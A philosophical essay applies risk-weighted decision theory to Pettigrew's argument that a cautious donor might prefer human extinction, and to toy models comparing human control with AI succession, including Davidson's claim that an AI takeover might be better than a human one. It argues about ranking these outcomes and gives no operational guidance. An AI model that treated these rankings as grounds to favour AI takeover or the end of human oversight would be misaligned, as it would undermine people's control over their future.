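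With k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund quickly overtakes the Quiet End Foundation as n increases. With k = 1.7, it overtakes only when n is nearly 5, and with k = 2, the Quiet End Foundation is still ahead at n = 9. Pettigrew concludes that a donor with k = 2 would need a very dramatic shift towards improving the future before preventing extinction became the better choice. By direct calculation, though, an n slightly above 10 is enough for every k up to 2.6, because the chance of a suffering-filled future is then below one in 100 million.

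Pettigrew accepts that the order would reverse if humanity's existence had enough value in itself, because that value would be added equally to the great, modest and suffering-filled futures. But he denies that our existence is good in itself. He thinks we value it because people can love one another, make things and be happy, and in the suffering-filled future they never do. If human cruelty causes the misery, that may make the future even worse. He answers appeals to people's preferences and to our debts to past generations in a similar way. He argues that most people want humanity to continue in a way that is good on balance, and that earlier generations presumably wanted the same, so neither wish gives us a reason to continue into universal misery.

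### Modest lives and unlikely great ones

At k = 1.5, adding a bonus of about 6 × 10¹¹ for existence to any future in which humanity survives is enough to put the Happy Future Fund ahead. This bonus is six times the value of the modest future, but less than a ten-millionth of the value of the great one. It has this effect because it would almost certainly go to the modest future.

The value of the modest future therefore matters. In Pettigrew's billion-year version, a total value of 10¹¹ is spread over 10¹⁹ years of life, so the average year is worth one hundred-millionth of a superb year, or about a third of a second of a superb life. He values the century before extinction at the same rate, so all the people who live during that century together count for about as much as 140 superb 70-year lives.

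If an average year in the modest future were worth seven times as much, still almost nothing, the Happy Future Fund would win at k = 1.5. At a little over ten times as much, it would win for every k up to 2.6. Someone who thinks most ordinary lives are clearly good will value the modest future much more highly than this. Pettigrew could reply that he means a future in which misery nearly cancels out happiness, and that his model also favours longtermists by leaving out moderately bad futures. Both points are fair, but the conclusion follows only if the future we are almost certain to get is nearly worthless.

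His checks also use only risk functions of the form xᵏ. The result changes with r(x) = x/(5 − 4x), which treats even-odds bets the same way as x²·⁶ and so is also at Buchak's limit. The Quiet End Foundation beats the status quo by about 24 million units with x²·⁶, but with x/(5 − 4x) the Happy Future Fund beats the status quo by about 156 million.

The second function reduces the weight of a tiny chance of something wonderful far less than the first does. Because Pettigrew assumes that the great future is a hundred times as likely as the suffering-filled one, the great future still outweighs it under the second function. Two donors could therefore agree about every even-odds bet and still disagree about whether humanity should continue. Few people have a settled attitude to one-in-100,000 chances, and questions about birds or money are unlikely to reveal one.

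### A challenge to longtermism

In the abstract of the published version, Pettigrew offers the result "not as an argument for hastening extinction, but as a challenge to longtermism". In the earlier text, he hopes that readers will neither redirect their donations nor abandon effective altruism, the movement whose framework he uses. He also admits that he doesn't know what the overall conclusion should be. He expects many people to take the result as a *reductio*, an argument that refutes a set of assumptions by showing that they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. The assumptions are that the value of a world is its total happiness minus its total suffering, that morality consists in bringing about valuable worlds, and that a cautious person may choose cautiously when doing so.

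An earlier blog version of the argument, Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), uses only three outcomes: painless extinction within a generation, a trillion happy lives and a trillion miserable ones. Giving to the Happy Future Fund raises the chance of the happy lives by 0.0002 of a percentage point and the chance of the miserable ones by half as much. The post claims that even a slightly risk-averse person should prefer giving to the Quiet End Foundation, which lowers both chances by 0.0001 of a percentage point. That depends on how likely the outcomes were to begin with, which the post doesn't state. At k = 1.1, the claim holds only if the chance of the happy lives is below about 1.7%. The author doesn't think that the argument obliges us to hasten our extinction, and says that people who agree with him need to find where it goes wrong.

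The post also explains why one donation might make both very good and very bad futures more likely. Research meant to make a technology safe can show people how to misuse it. This is plausible for some work, but in the later model Pettigrew gets the same effect more simply, because raising the chance that people survive raises the chance of every kind of future that includes them.

### Better ways to avoid a suffering-filled future

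Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that the donor has better options than either charity. Someone who fears a suffering-filled future can work directly on what might cause it, such as permanent totalitarian rule or the persistence of war and factory farming. Suppose that this work and the Quiet End Foundation would reduce the probability of a suffering-filled future by the same amount. The direct work would shift that probability to a modest or great future, while the Quiet End Foundation would shift it to extinction. Every risk function gives positive weight to improvements, so the direct work is better whatever the donor's attitude to risk.

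On Pettigrew's figures, the Quiet End Foundation is an inefficient protection against suffering. It raises the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 but lowers the chance of a suffering-filled future by only about one in a trillion. Nearly all of that added chance of extinction comes from the modest future. At k = 1.5, a third charity that moved the same one-in-a-trillion chance from the suffering-filled future to the modest one would raise the score by 15.2 million units, compared with 8.9 million for the Quiet End Foundation. It would still raise the score by more than the Foundation does if it achieved only 60% of that reduction.

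Kowalczyk and Venkatesh admit that such threats are hard to remove and may return, so someone might still think extinction would protect against them more effectively. Their second objection is that an attempt to hasten extinction could make a suffering-filled future more likely. They doubt that humanity would ever end by everyone's free choice. An attempt that didn't rely on free choice would cause suffering now, and if it failed, it might leave the survivors in a worse position to build a good world. Pettigrew's model leaves out this possibility, because the Quiet End Foundation is peaceful by definition and can only lower the chance of every future in which humanity survives.

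The model leaves almost no room for such a mistake. At k = 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation loses its whole advantage over the status quo if about one part in 17 million of the probability it was meant to move to extinction goes to the suffering-filled future instead. If more than about one part in ten million goes there, the status quo is better for every risk function, because the worst future has become more likely and both of the better ones less likely. Nobody could know the effects of such an attempt that precisely. The argument therefore fails as practical advice, even for someone who accepts the rule, the utilities and the probabilities.

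### Waiting for a better choice

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reject the practical conclusion, but they think risk-weighting weakens one of the usual reasons for keeping humanity going, which is that people who survive can learn more and gain new abilities.

They imagine two planets, Earth and one that humans can't yet reach. There is a 30% chance that all civilisations become dystopias and a 70% chance that they all become utopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. For someone with r(x) = x², this gamble scores −2 on a single planet, so they would prefer both planets to be empty. If humanity ends now, civilisation still develops on the other planet, and the score is −2. If humanity waits, it has a 50% chance of becoming able to prevent civilisation there, after which it would end its own too.

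Waiting halves the chance of a dystopia on the other planet, from 30% to 15%, so someone who cared only about avoiding suffering would wait. But waiting also halves the chance of a utopia, from 70% to 35%. The weight the rule gives the dystopia falls from 0.51 to 0.28, while the weight it gives the utopia falls further, from 0.49 to 0.12. Waiting therefore scores −15.5, which is lower than the score for ending sooner, so the rule recommends ending sooner.

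This is odd, because the chooser passes up an ability that they would use if they had it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon the rule. The example is unrealistic, but it affects the case for keeping humans in charge so that they can decide about AI succession later. Under expected utility theory, being able to choose later can only help, provided that waiting has no downside and the later choice is a good one. A risk-weighted chooser can't assume this.

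### Ranking futures without choosing a policy

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's objections concern what the donor should do. In a note, they separate this from the question of whether the empty future is better than humanity's prospects. They say extinction sooner might still be better than extinction later if those were the only options, but that there are others.

With only those options, the rule still favours extinction on Pettigrew's figures. Certain extinction within a century would score 10⁴ for every risk function, while the status quo scores about −1.1 × 10¹² at k = 1.5. For the status quo to rank higher, direct work would have to cut the chance of a suffering-filled future from one in 10 million to about one in 36 million at k = 1.5, or about one in 200 million at k = 2. These are reductions of 72% and 95%, whereas a single donation buys a one-in-a-trillion improvement. So the existence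 of better policies doesn't change how the rule ranks the two prospects as they are now.

The two comparisons can give different answers for the same person. At k = 1.4, certain extinction scores higher than the status quo, but so does donating to the Happy Future Fund, which makes extinction slightly less likely. This is because the weight of the great future grows faster than its probability, so a small increase in that probability adds more value, per unit of probability, than the probability it already has.

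People who ask whether AI systems without consciousness should succeed humanity face something closer to a comparison of whole prospects, since the result might be an empty future instead of a small change in the odds. If they accept Pettigrew's utilities and a risk function like x¹·⁵, they can't defend human control just by pointing out that better ways to reduce suffering exist. They have to show either that humans will use them and greatly reduce the danger, or that the modest future is worth more than he assumes.

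## Where do empty, suffering-filled and modest futures rank?

Pettigrew's argument depends on both the order of the four futures and the distances between them. Because an outcome's weight depends on its rank, adding a new worst outcome changes the weights of all the outcomes above it. Other theories of value can rank the futures differently, and some put the modest future below the empty one.

### A new worst outcome

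Suppose someone with r(x) = x² thinks there is a 20% chance of an empty future and an 80% chance of a good one. The empty future is the worst possibility, so its weight is 1 − r(0.8), or 0.36. They then realise that there is also a 10% chance of a suffering-filled future, and scale the other two probabilities down to 18% and 72%.

| Future | Probability before | Weight before | Probability after | Weight after |
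|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Empty | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Suffering-filled | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The empty future's new weight is r(0.9) − r(0.72), or 0.29. The weight is lower partly because the empty future is now less likely. If nothing were worse, an 18% chance of an empty future would have a weight of 0.33. The rest of the drop, from 0.33 to 0.29, occurs because the empty future is no longer the worst outcome.

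A weight of 0.29 is still well above the empty future's probability, so this person still treats it as a bad result. The larger change is that some of the probability taken from the empty future now goes to the suffering-filled one. Before, all of it went to the good future, and a small shift raised this person's score about 1.6 times as much as it raised expected utility, so caution was an extra reason to prevent extinction.

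Suppose that preventing extinction leaves the odds of the good future against the suffering-filled one at 72 to 10. Preventing extinction then raises expected utility as long as the suffering-filled future is less than 7.2 times as bad as the good future is good. For the person with r(x) = x², the limit is about 5.8 times. If the suffering-filled future is 6.5 times as bad, preventing extinction raises expected utility but lowers this person's score. The same risk function changes from a reason for preventing extinction to a reason against it because the list of possible outcomes is longer.

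In Pettigrew's model, a suffering-filled future is so unlikely that including it barely changes the weight of extinction. The change in extinction's rank therefore has almost no effect on his result.

### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak applied her rule to the long-run future in her 2019 Parfit Memorial Lecture, and her advice can look like the opposite of Pettigrew's. According to Pettigrew, she concludes that morality requires us to spend a fixed sum on preventing extinction rather than on people's health now, but on their health now rather than on better odds of a wonderful future. The transcript from the Global Priorities Institute (2019), the Oxford research centre that hosted the lecture, supports a weaker conclusion.

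Buchak compares three kinds of programme. A health programme brings a modest, nearly certain benefit. "Existential insurance" lowers a small chance of something terrible, such as extinction, nuclear war or catastrophic global warming. An "existential lottery ticket" raises a small chance of something wonderful, such as colonising other galaxies or escaping natural death. She assumes that all three raise expected utility by the same amount and asks which a cautious person should prefer.

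Buchak, in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, the published version, gives the bad event a utility of −100, the neutral state 0 and the good event 100. She leaves the chances of the two extreme events open. If each has a 10% chance, the results for r(x) = x² are:

| Programme | What it changes | Gain in expected utility | Gain in REU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | Cuts the chance of the bad event from 10% to 9% | 1 | 1.81 |
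| Health programme | Raises the neutral state from 0 to 1.25 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Existential lottery ticket | Raises the chance of the good event from 10% to 11% | 1 | 0.21 |

Any strictly convex risk function puts the three in this order, because it favours benefits that go to worse outcomes. But the order holds only when the programmes are equally good on average, a condition Pettigrew's summary leaves out. In the lecture, Buchak says that a health programme has to be a lot better than the insurance to justify choosing it, and denies that her conclusion is simply to buy the insurance. With the figures above, the health programme would need 1.81 times the insurance's expected benefit, and the lottery ticket would need to add just over four percentage points instead of one to match the health programme.

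Buchak notes an exception for extremely cautious people. Insurance that makes a disaster less likely doesn't make it any less bad if it happens, so someone who cares almost only about the worst case would prefer a benefit that reaches people even then. If the disaster has a 10% chance of happening, that preference requires a k of about 37 or more, far above any value Buchak suggests is reasonable.

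None of her examples includes an outcome worse than extinction, which explains how one rule can support both her advice and Pettigrew's. Preventing extinction is insurance if extinction is the worst thing that can happen. If a suffering-filled future is also possible, preventing extinction still insures against an empty future, but it also adds a chance of a great future and a small risk of the worst outcome.

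Buchak's definition of insurance covers protection against any unlikely event that is much worse than everything else that might happen. Work that makes a suffering-filled future less likely and a modest one more likely fits this definition exactly. Her framework therefore supports Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's view that someone afraid of such a future should work against it directly.

Whether an option works as insurance also depends on the risks already in the world. Buchak illustrates this with a donor who has $200 to give to two charities, each with an independent 50% chance of doing 1 or 2 units of good per $100. If the donor's risk function is r(x) = x², giving everything to one charity has a risk-weighted expected utility of 2.5 and splitting the money has 2.625, although both plans have an expected value of 3. But if one charity does more good precisely when some existing danger strikes,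 it insures against that danger, and the cautious donor may do better to give it everything.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The lecture also covers ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Insurance estimated to cut the chance of a disaster by about one percentage point might cut it by two points or by none. Buchak describes α-maximin, which takes a weighted average of an option's scores under the most optimistic and the most pessimistic probabilities, with weight α on the optimistic score. Someone who dislikes ambiguity gives the pessimistic score more weight.

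Ambiguity of this kind makes both insurance and lottery tickets look worse compared with a health programme whose effects are well known. A person who dislikes both risk and ambiguity could therefore rank either insurance or the health programme higher. In the lecture, Buchak argues that moral choices should be cautious about risk but neutral about ambiguity. The published article leaves both questions open.

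The chance of a suffering-filled future is far more ambiguous than the effect of a malaria net. Suppose it could be anywhere from one in a billion to one in a million, with Pettigrew's other figures unchanged. At k = 1.5, the status quo scores about 4 × 10¹¹ on the optimistic figure, well above the 10⁴ for certain extinction within a century, but about −1.5 × 10¹³ on the pessimistic one. Someone who gives the pessimistic score even 3% of the weight will rank the status quo below extinction. Someone neutral about ambiguity gives it 50% and so ranks them the same way, because the pessimistic score is much further below zero than the optimistic score is above it.

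### When modest lives make a world worse

All of this assumes the order of the four futures. Buchak points out that calling some events massively better or worse than the present depends on a particular way of adding up what is good. Pettigrew uses the total view, which ranks any world with more happiness than suffering above an empty one.

Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, defines critical-level views as those on which an extra life improves a population only if its welfare is above some fixed level. In the usual version, this level is higher than the point at which a life becomes worth living, and each life adds its welfare minus the critical level. Adding many people with lives barely worth living therefore makes the world worse.

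This changes where Pettigrew's modest future ranks. In its billion-year version, an average year is worth about a third of a second of superb life, so a 70-year life is worth about 22 seconds. Any critical level above that gives this future a negative value. With a critical level of one superb year per lifetime, each of its roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁷ lives falls short by almost the whole year, so its value is about −1.4 × 10¹⁷ instead of 10¹¹. The century before extinction has far fewer people and a value of about −1.4 × 10¹⁰, so extinction ranks above the modest future.

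A critical-level view hardly changes the value of the shorter, happier version of the modest future, because its 1.4 billion people live superbly for 70 years each, far above the critical level. Pettigrew could group the two versions together because their total welfare is the same, but the critical-level view ranks this one above the empty future and the other below it.

If the modest future is the billion-year version, a critical level of only about six hours of superb life per lifetime is enough to make extinction better in expected utility as well. The conclusion doesn't require risk aversion, which can even weaken the argument. Suppose there is a 72% chance of this modest future, an 18% chance of an empty one and a 10% chance of a suffering-filled one. On the total view, someone with r(x) = x² gives the modest future a weight of 0.52 and the empty one 0.29. On the critical-level view,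 the empty future is the best of the three, so the modest future's weight rises to 0.78 and the empty one's falls to 0.03. Moving a little probability from the modest future to the empty one then raises this person's score only about 36% as much as it raises expected utility, because risk aversion gives less weight to an unlikely best outcome.

Critical-range views, which Thornley also discusses, replace the single critical level with a range. Adding a life with welfare inside the range makes the world neither better nor worse, but the two worlds aren't equally good either. The REU formula can't handle this because it requires all outcomes to be ranked from worst to best. A chooser could calculate the score for each level in the range and act only when the same option scores highest at every level, but that rule isn't part of REU.

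Thornley raises objections to both kinds of view. The best-known objection to critical levels is that they can favour adding misery over adding mild happiness. Suppose the critical level is one superb year. Adding one life as bad as ten superb years are good then lowers the world's value by 11 superb years. Adding 23 people whose lives are each worth half a superb year lowers it by 11.5, so adding the one miserable life would be better. Many philosophers consider this decisive against critical levels, and the same objection counts against using them to rank a future of mildly happy people below an empty one.

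### Value beyond welfare

Other theories instead move the modest future up the ranking. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) describes several. Johann Frick thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art and wonders of nature are. Samuel Scheffler also thinks humanity's own value gives us a reason to extend the chain of generations in conditions where people can flourish. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that past people's sacrifices for later generations will have been worthwhile only if those generations exist and have lives worth living.

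These views widen the gap between modest and empty futures, and a small bonus for humanity's existence is enough to reverse the donor's choice in Pettigrew's model. The bonus would have to exceed 10¹⁹, the value of a great future, to lift the suffering-filled future above the empty one. Frick accepts that very bad lives would defeat the reason to keep humanity going, and the sacrifices that concern Kaczmarek and Beard would be wasted if their beneficiaries were miserable.

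Fanciullo rejects all such views. He starts with a future in which everyone's life is barely worth living, which nearly everyone would rank above extinction. He then makes the lives barely not worth living, one at a time, until every life is bad. If only welfare counts, the future becomes worse than extinction as soon as the bad outweighs the good. If humanity also has value of its own, some futures with more bad than good will still rank above extinction, which Fanciullo finds implausible. He thinks defenders of these views can avoid this result only by adopting an arbitrary rule about when humanity's value counts.

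The argument is weakest near the turning point. Someone who thinks humanity matters in itself should expect its existence to outweigh a tiny surplus of bad lives, since otherwise they would hardly be valuing it at all. The argument gets stronger as the surplus grows, because they then have to say how much misery humanity's existence can outweigh. REU also requires that number, because it depends on how much better one outcome is than another, not just on their order.

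### Suffering that no happiness can offset

The strongest challenge to this ranking comes from views on which suffering outweighs happiness. Mogensen (2022) presents an argument in *The weight of suffering* that some suffering is so deep that no amount of wellbeing can compensate for it. Its two main premises are that some number of terrible lives is worse than any number of lives that are barely not worth living, and that adding happy people makes a world worse if enough people with bad lives come with them.

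Adding any number of happy people to a world, together with enough people whose lives are barely not worth living, makes the world worse, by the second premise. Replacing the mildly bad lives with terrible ones makes it worse again, by the first premise. So adding the happy people and the terrible lives together makes the world worse than it was at the start, however many happy people there are. The argument also assumes that a comparison between two groups doesn't depend on who else exists, and that if one world is worse than a second and the second is worse than a third, the first is worse than the third.

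If Mogensen's conclusion is right, many long futures rank below an empty one. Pettigrew's modest future may include many miserable lives. In his great future the vast majority live superbly, but a minority may not. If one person in a billion were in agony throughout their life, that would be 10 billion years of agony. If the suffering in both futures is enough to make them worse than the empty one, the empty future is the best of the four. Certain extinction then has the highest risk-weighted expected utility on any risk function, so a person's attitude to risk makes no difference to whether they should prefer it.

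Mogensen considers whether to accept the conclusion and what people who reject it may have to accept instead. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* replies that such a view need not make extinction desirable all things considered. A claim about which populations are better can be combined with other principles about value, and how extinction comes about can also matter. The reply also questions whether extinction would be bad if it resulted from people freely choosing not to have children.

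A milder view multiplies suffering by some factor but still allows happiness to outweigh it. If the suffering-filled future counts for ten times as much, the tipping point in Pettigrew's model falls from 1.41 to 1.2, as it would if that future were ten times as likely. The modest future's value is even more sensitive to the weight on suffering. Suppose its average year contains suffering equal to 1% of a superb year and just enough happiness to leave Pettigrew's tiny surplus. Giving suffering one part in a million more weight than happiness is then enough to cancel the surplus. Giving it 10% more weight gives the modest future a value of about −10¹⁶, and expected utility theory then favours extinction too.

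It is hard to know how much suffering should count. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) asks readers to choose between immediate extinction and an hour of electric shock torture followed by a period of pleasure. It quotes Jacobo Timerman, who survived torture in Argentina and found its pain impossible to convey, and adds that people seem to find it hard to remember what agony is like. If so, most people who weigh torture against happiness underestimate the torture. That is a reason to distrust the convenient assumption that the worst pain is only as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, though it doesn't show that no happiness could make up for torture.

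### A civilisation that feels nothing

An AI civilisation without consciousness is a live possibility. The top guess in If Anyone Builds It's *Losing the Future*, which warns about superintelligent AI, is that superintelligences could reshape the universe without being conscious. The chess computer Deep Blue played well without feeling anything, and the most efficient way to make decisions need not involve pleasure or pain. The page stresses that this is only a guess. If it is correct, the rank of such a civilisation depends on the theory of value:

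| Theory of value | Where a non-conscious AI civilisation ranks |
|---|---|
| Total welfare, if welfare requires experience | Level with the empty future and just below the modest one |
| Critical level of one superb year per lifetime | Level with the empty future and above the billion-year modest one |
| Humanity has value of its own | Level with the empty future and further below the modest one |
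| Achievements have value of their own | Above the empty future and possibly above the modest one |
| Some suffering cannot be offset | Level with the empty future and above every future with enough such suffering |
| Welfare is getting what one wants, with or without experience | Anywhere, depending on whether the machines get what they want |

In two of these rows, the civilisation ranks high only because it contains nobody who could have a bad life. Only the fourth and last rows support welcoming AI succession because of what the machines would build.

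Pettigrew tests the idea that achievements have value of their own, but he applies it only to a great human future. If that future's achievements were worth as much as its happiness, and non-conscious machines produced the same achievements, the machines' civilisation would be worth 10¹⁹. Even if the achievements were worth only a hundred-millionth of that, the machines' civilisation would be worth as much as the modest future.

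Someone can accept that achievements matter and still think that the output of machines without experience adds no value, on the grounds that a proof is an achievement only if somebody understands it, or that music is worth nothing if nobody ever hears it. A similar question arises about the value of humanity. Pettigrew mentions a version on which this value belongs to a wider class, such as intelligent beings or moral agents. Machines without experience might count as intelligent beings, but it is more doubtful whether they could be moral agents.

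A chooser who can't decide between these views can treat the doubt as part of the gamble. Buchak allows for this when she says that uncertainty about how much good a charity does may come from uncertainty about what is good. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a non-conscious AI civilisation and an 80% chance of a good human future. If the AI civilisation is no better than an empty world, someone with r(x) = x² values the gamble at 64% of the good future's value. If they instead see an even chance that the machines' achievements are worth as much as the good future, the figure rises to 81%. Expected utility rises by less, from 80% to 90%.

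This calculation requires a common scale for achievements and welfare, and there is no agreed way to find one. The chooser must also allow for being wrong about whether the machines are conscious. If there is an even chance that they are conscious and suffering, half of the 20% moves to the bottom of the ranking. That half has a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.17 for the half that remains an empty future, and its utility could be as low as −10¹⁹.

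## What happens to caution about AI succession when suffering can occur either way?

Nobody appears to have published an application of REU to the choice between human control and AI succession. The closest thing is a comment by a reader called alejandro on *Longtermism risk and extinction*, Pettigrew's post of his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. alejandro says that attitudes to risk matter for ranking the possible results of artificial general intelligence, and so for AI strategy. The comment cites Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that learning how to value "paperclipping", a future in which an AI turns everything to some worthless end, could be as useful as learning how likely it is. alejandro adds that the long happy and long miserable futures would be among the alternatives, but doesn't score any of them.

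The economist Charles Jones uses a different method to calculate how much risk from AI is worth taking if it could bring either rapid growth or human extinction. In his models, caution comes from the diminishing utility of extra consumption. With logarithmic utility, the gains can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 or more, the acceptable risk is much lower. Pettigrew's scale does not allow for this kind of caution. Jones also considers only extinction as the catastrophe, so he leaves out futures worse than an empty one.

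Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares an AI that seizes power with a person or small group who uses AI to seize it. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would. The version on the forum LessWrong considers the spread of values as well as the average. A future AI's values could be almost anything, whereas people know roughly how kind or cruel humans can be. Because a takeover is a sign that whoever carried it out has worse values than average, the AI's wider spread could count against it even if its average is better. A risk function can change the choice between two options when one has a better average but a wider spread.

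### Two lotteries

A small model with invented numbers shows how this works. The numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not forecasts. A suffering-filled future has a utility of −100. The table lists the other three futures and their probabilities if no suffering-filled future occurs.

| Future | Utility | Human control | AI succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 100 | 30% | 60% |
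| Modest | 10 | 60% | 20% |
| Empty | 0 | 10% | 20% |

AI succession has more extreme outcomes than human control. A great future is twice as likely because well-made artificial minds might live very well. An empty future is also twice as likely, because the successors might feel nothing. The modest future is worth a tenth of a great one, which gives ordinary lives far more value than Pettigrew's scale does.

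Someone with the risk function r(x) = x² scores the two options like this:

- Human control: r(0.9) × 10 + r(0.3) × 90 = 8.1 + 8.1 = 16.2
- AI succession: r(0.8) × 10 + r(0.6) × 90 = 6.4 + 32.4 = 38.8

The expected utilities are 36 for human control and 62 for AI succession, and both methods rank AI succession higher. The extra chance of an empty future under AI succession doesn't reverse this ranking for anyone with a reasonable degree of caution. Among risk functions of the form xᵏ, human control overtakes AI succession only when k is nearly 7, well above Buchak's tentative limit of about 2.6. With these numbers, a cautious case for human control has to rest on the danger of suffering.

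### Adding the suffering-filled future

Suppose that an option also has a chance s of leading to a suffering-filled future, and that the other three futures keep their proportions. The score now starts at −100. There is a chance of 1 − s of reaching at least 0, an improvement of 100. Above that, the improvements are the same as before, but the probability of each is multiplied by 1 − s. Because the risk function squares every probability, every decision weight is multiplied by (1 − s)²:

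REU with suffering = −100 + (1 − s)² × (100 + REU without suffering)

If AI succession has a 10% chance of leading to a suffering-filled future, it scores −100 + 0.81 × 138.8, or 12.4. The next table gives the scores for three combinations of chances. The last column also includes a guaranteed empty future, which scores 0. A chooser could bring that about by letting humanity end and leaving the world to machines known to have no experiences.

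| Chance of a suffering-filled future | REU of human control | REU of AI succession | Expected utility of human control | Expected utility of AI succession | Highest REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 under human control, 10% under AI | 16.2 | 12.4 | 36.0 | 45.8 | Human control |
| 10% under both | −5.9 | 12.4 | 22.4 | 45.8 | AI succession |
| 20% under both | −25.6 | −11.2 | 8.8 | 29.6 | Empty future |

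If only AI succession can lead to vast suffering, the table supports the usual case for caution. The cautious person gives up 9.8 units of expected utility to avoid a 10% chance of the worst future. Human control ranks higher only when k is above about 1.76, so someone with k = 1.5, which Pettigrew calls moderate, would still choose AI succession.

If human control also has a 10% chance of a suffering-filled future and everything else stays the same, its score falls from 16.2 to −5.9, while the score for AI succession stays at 12.4. The person who chose human control now chooses AI succession, and would even prefer an empty future for certain to human control, although their attitude to risk and their opinion of AI haven't changed.

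If vast suffering has a 20% chance under both human and AI control, the empty future scores highest, even though both options have positive expected utility. With r(x) = x², the worst future gets a weight of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, which is nearly twice its probability. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives a simpler example, in which a bet with equal chances of losing 100 and winning 200 has an expected value of 50 but scores −25 with the same r.

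### How large a difference caution needs

Let s_H be the chance of a suffering-filled future under human control and s_A the chance under AI succession. By the formula, human control scores higher than AI succession when

(1 − s_H)² × 116.2 > (1 − s_A)² × 138.8

Dividing and taking square roots gives the condition

(1 − s_A) / (1 − s_H) < 0.915

Human control ranks above AI succession only if the chance of avoiding vast suffering is more than 8.5% lower, in relative terms, under AI succession. If human control has no chance of vast suffering, the chance under AI succession must be above 8.5%. If the chance under human control is 5%, the chance under AI succession must be above 13.1%. If the chance under human control is 10%, the chance under AI succession must be above 17.7%, but an empty future then ranks above both.

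A person who maximises expected utility can reach the same verdict, but needs a larger difference. The ratio has to be below 136/162, or 0.840, so if human control carries no risk of vast suffering, AI succession must carry a risk above 16%. Squaring the probabilities roughly halves the required difference but doesn't eliminate it.

A certain empty future scores 0, so comparing each option with it gives two more thresholds. Human control scores below 0 when (1 − s_H)² is less than 100/116.2, which happens when s_H is above 7.2%. AI succession scores below 0 when (1 − s_A)² is less than 100/138.8, which happens when s_A is above 15.1%. If both options have the same chance of leading to vast suffering, and that chance is between 7.2% and 15.1%, a certain empty future ranks above human control and below AI succession.

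Other degrees of caution change all three thresholds:

| Risk function | AI's chance must exceed this for human control to win, if human control has none | Empty future beats human control above | Empty future beats AI succession above |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (expected utility) | 16.0% | 26.5% | 38.3% |
| x¹·⁵ | 11.8% | 13.0% | 23.3% |
| x² | 8.5% | 7.2% | 15.1% |
| x²·⁶ | 5.6% | 4.1% | 9.4% |

If only AI succession is dangerous, greater caution strengthens the case for human control. But if human control could also lead to vast suffering, greater caution lowers the chance of such a future that is enough to make human control worse than an empty world. At Buchak's limit, a 4.1% chance is enough. Someone who appeals to extreme caution against AI succession therefore needs to be very confident that humans would avoid such a future in the long run.

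The severity of the worst future also matters. If its utility is −1,000 instead of −100 and r(x) = x², human control with no chance of suffering beats AI succession once AI's chance of the worst future is above 1.1%, compared with 2.4% under expected utility. An empty future beats human control if human control has more than a 0.8% chance of leading to the worst future, and it beats AI succession if AI's chance is above 1.9%. As the worst future gets worse without limit, the difference in its probability needed to favor one option shrinks towards zero, and the choice depends on which option is less likely to lead there. Someone who thinks the worst future is that bad should care very little whether one option is more likely to produce a great future.

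### Why an equal danger cancels out

In the model, AI succession beats human control when both have the same chance of leading to vast suffering, whether that chance is 0%, 10% or 20%. More generally, if r is a power function, xᵏ, adding the same chance of the same worst outcome to two options never changes their order.

The proof uses the fact that for a power function r(ab) = r(a) × r(b). Let the worst utility be −W, and suppose that every other outcome of either option is better than this. Let an option's other utilities run from u₁ up to uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of doing at least as well as uᵢ if the worst outcome doesn't occur. After adding a chance s of the worst outcome, the option's score is

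−W + r(1 − s)(u₁ + W) + r((1 − s)P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r((1 − s)Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Each weight contains the factor r(1 − s), or (1 − s)ᵏ, which can be taken outside. What remains inside is W plus the option's original score, so

REU with the danger = −W + (1 − s)ᵏ × (W + REU without the danger)

If two options have the same s, this formula multiplies both their values by the same positive number and then subtracts the same W, so the option that was ahead stays ahead, but by less. AI succession leads by 22.6 when nobody can bring about vast suffering, by 18.3 when both options have a 10% chance of it, and by 14.5 when both have a 20% chance.

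For anyone with such a risk function, a danger that is equally likely under human control and AI succession therefore gives no reason to prefer either one. A cautious person who favors human control because they fear what AI systems might do to conscious beings has to show that humans are less likely to do it. The danger can still make both options worse than an empty future, where it doesn't exist.

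This also applies to a danger that is only partly shared. Suppose the chance of a suffering-filled future is 5% under human control and 10% under AI succession. The chances of escaping it are then 95% and 90%, a ratio of 0.947. The ratio would be the same if the chance were zero under human control and about 5.3% under AI succession, so the two options rank in the same order in both situations. In this model, AI succession ranks higher because 0.947 is above 0.915. Someone who heard only the 10% figure and assumed that humans would never cause such suffering would choose human control.

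### A risk function for which it doesn't cancel

Other risk functions, such as r(x) = (x + x²)/2, don't have this property. This function is halfway between expected utility and the squared function. It is convex, so anyone who uses it is risk-avoidant throughout. Suppose human control would certainly produce a good future worth 73, while AI succession has an 80% chance of a great future worth 100 and a 20% chance of an empty one.

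| | Human control: 73 for certain | AI succession: 80% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of a suffering-filled future | 73 | 72 |
| 50% chance of −100 under both | −35.1 | −34.5 |

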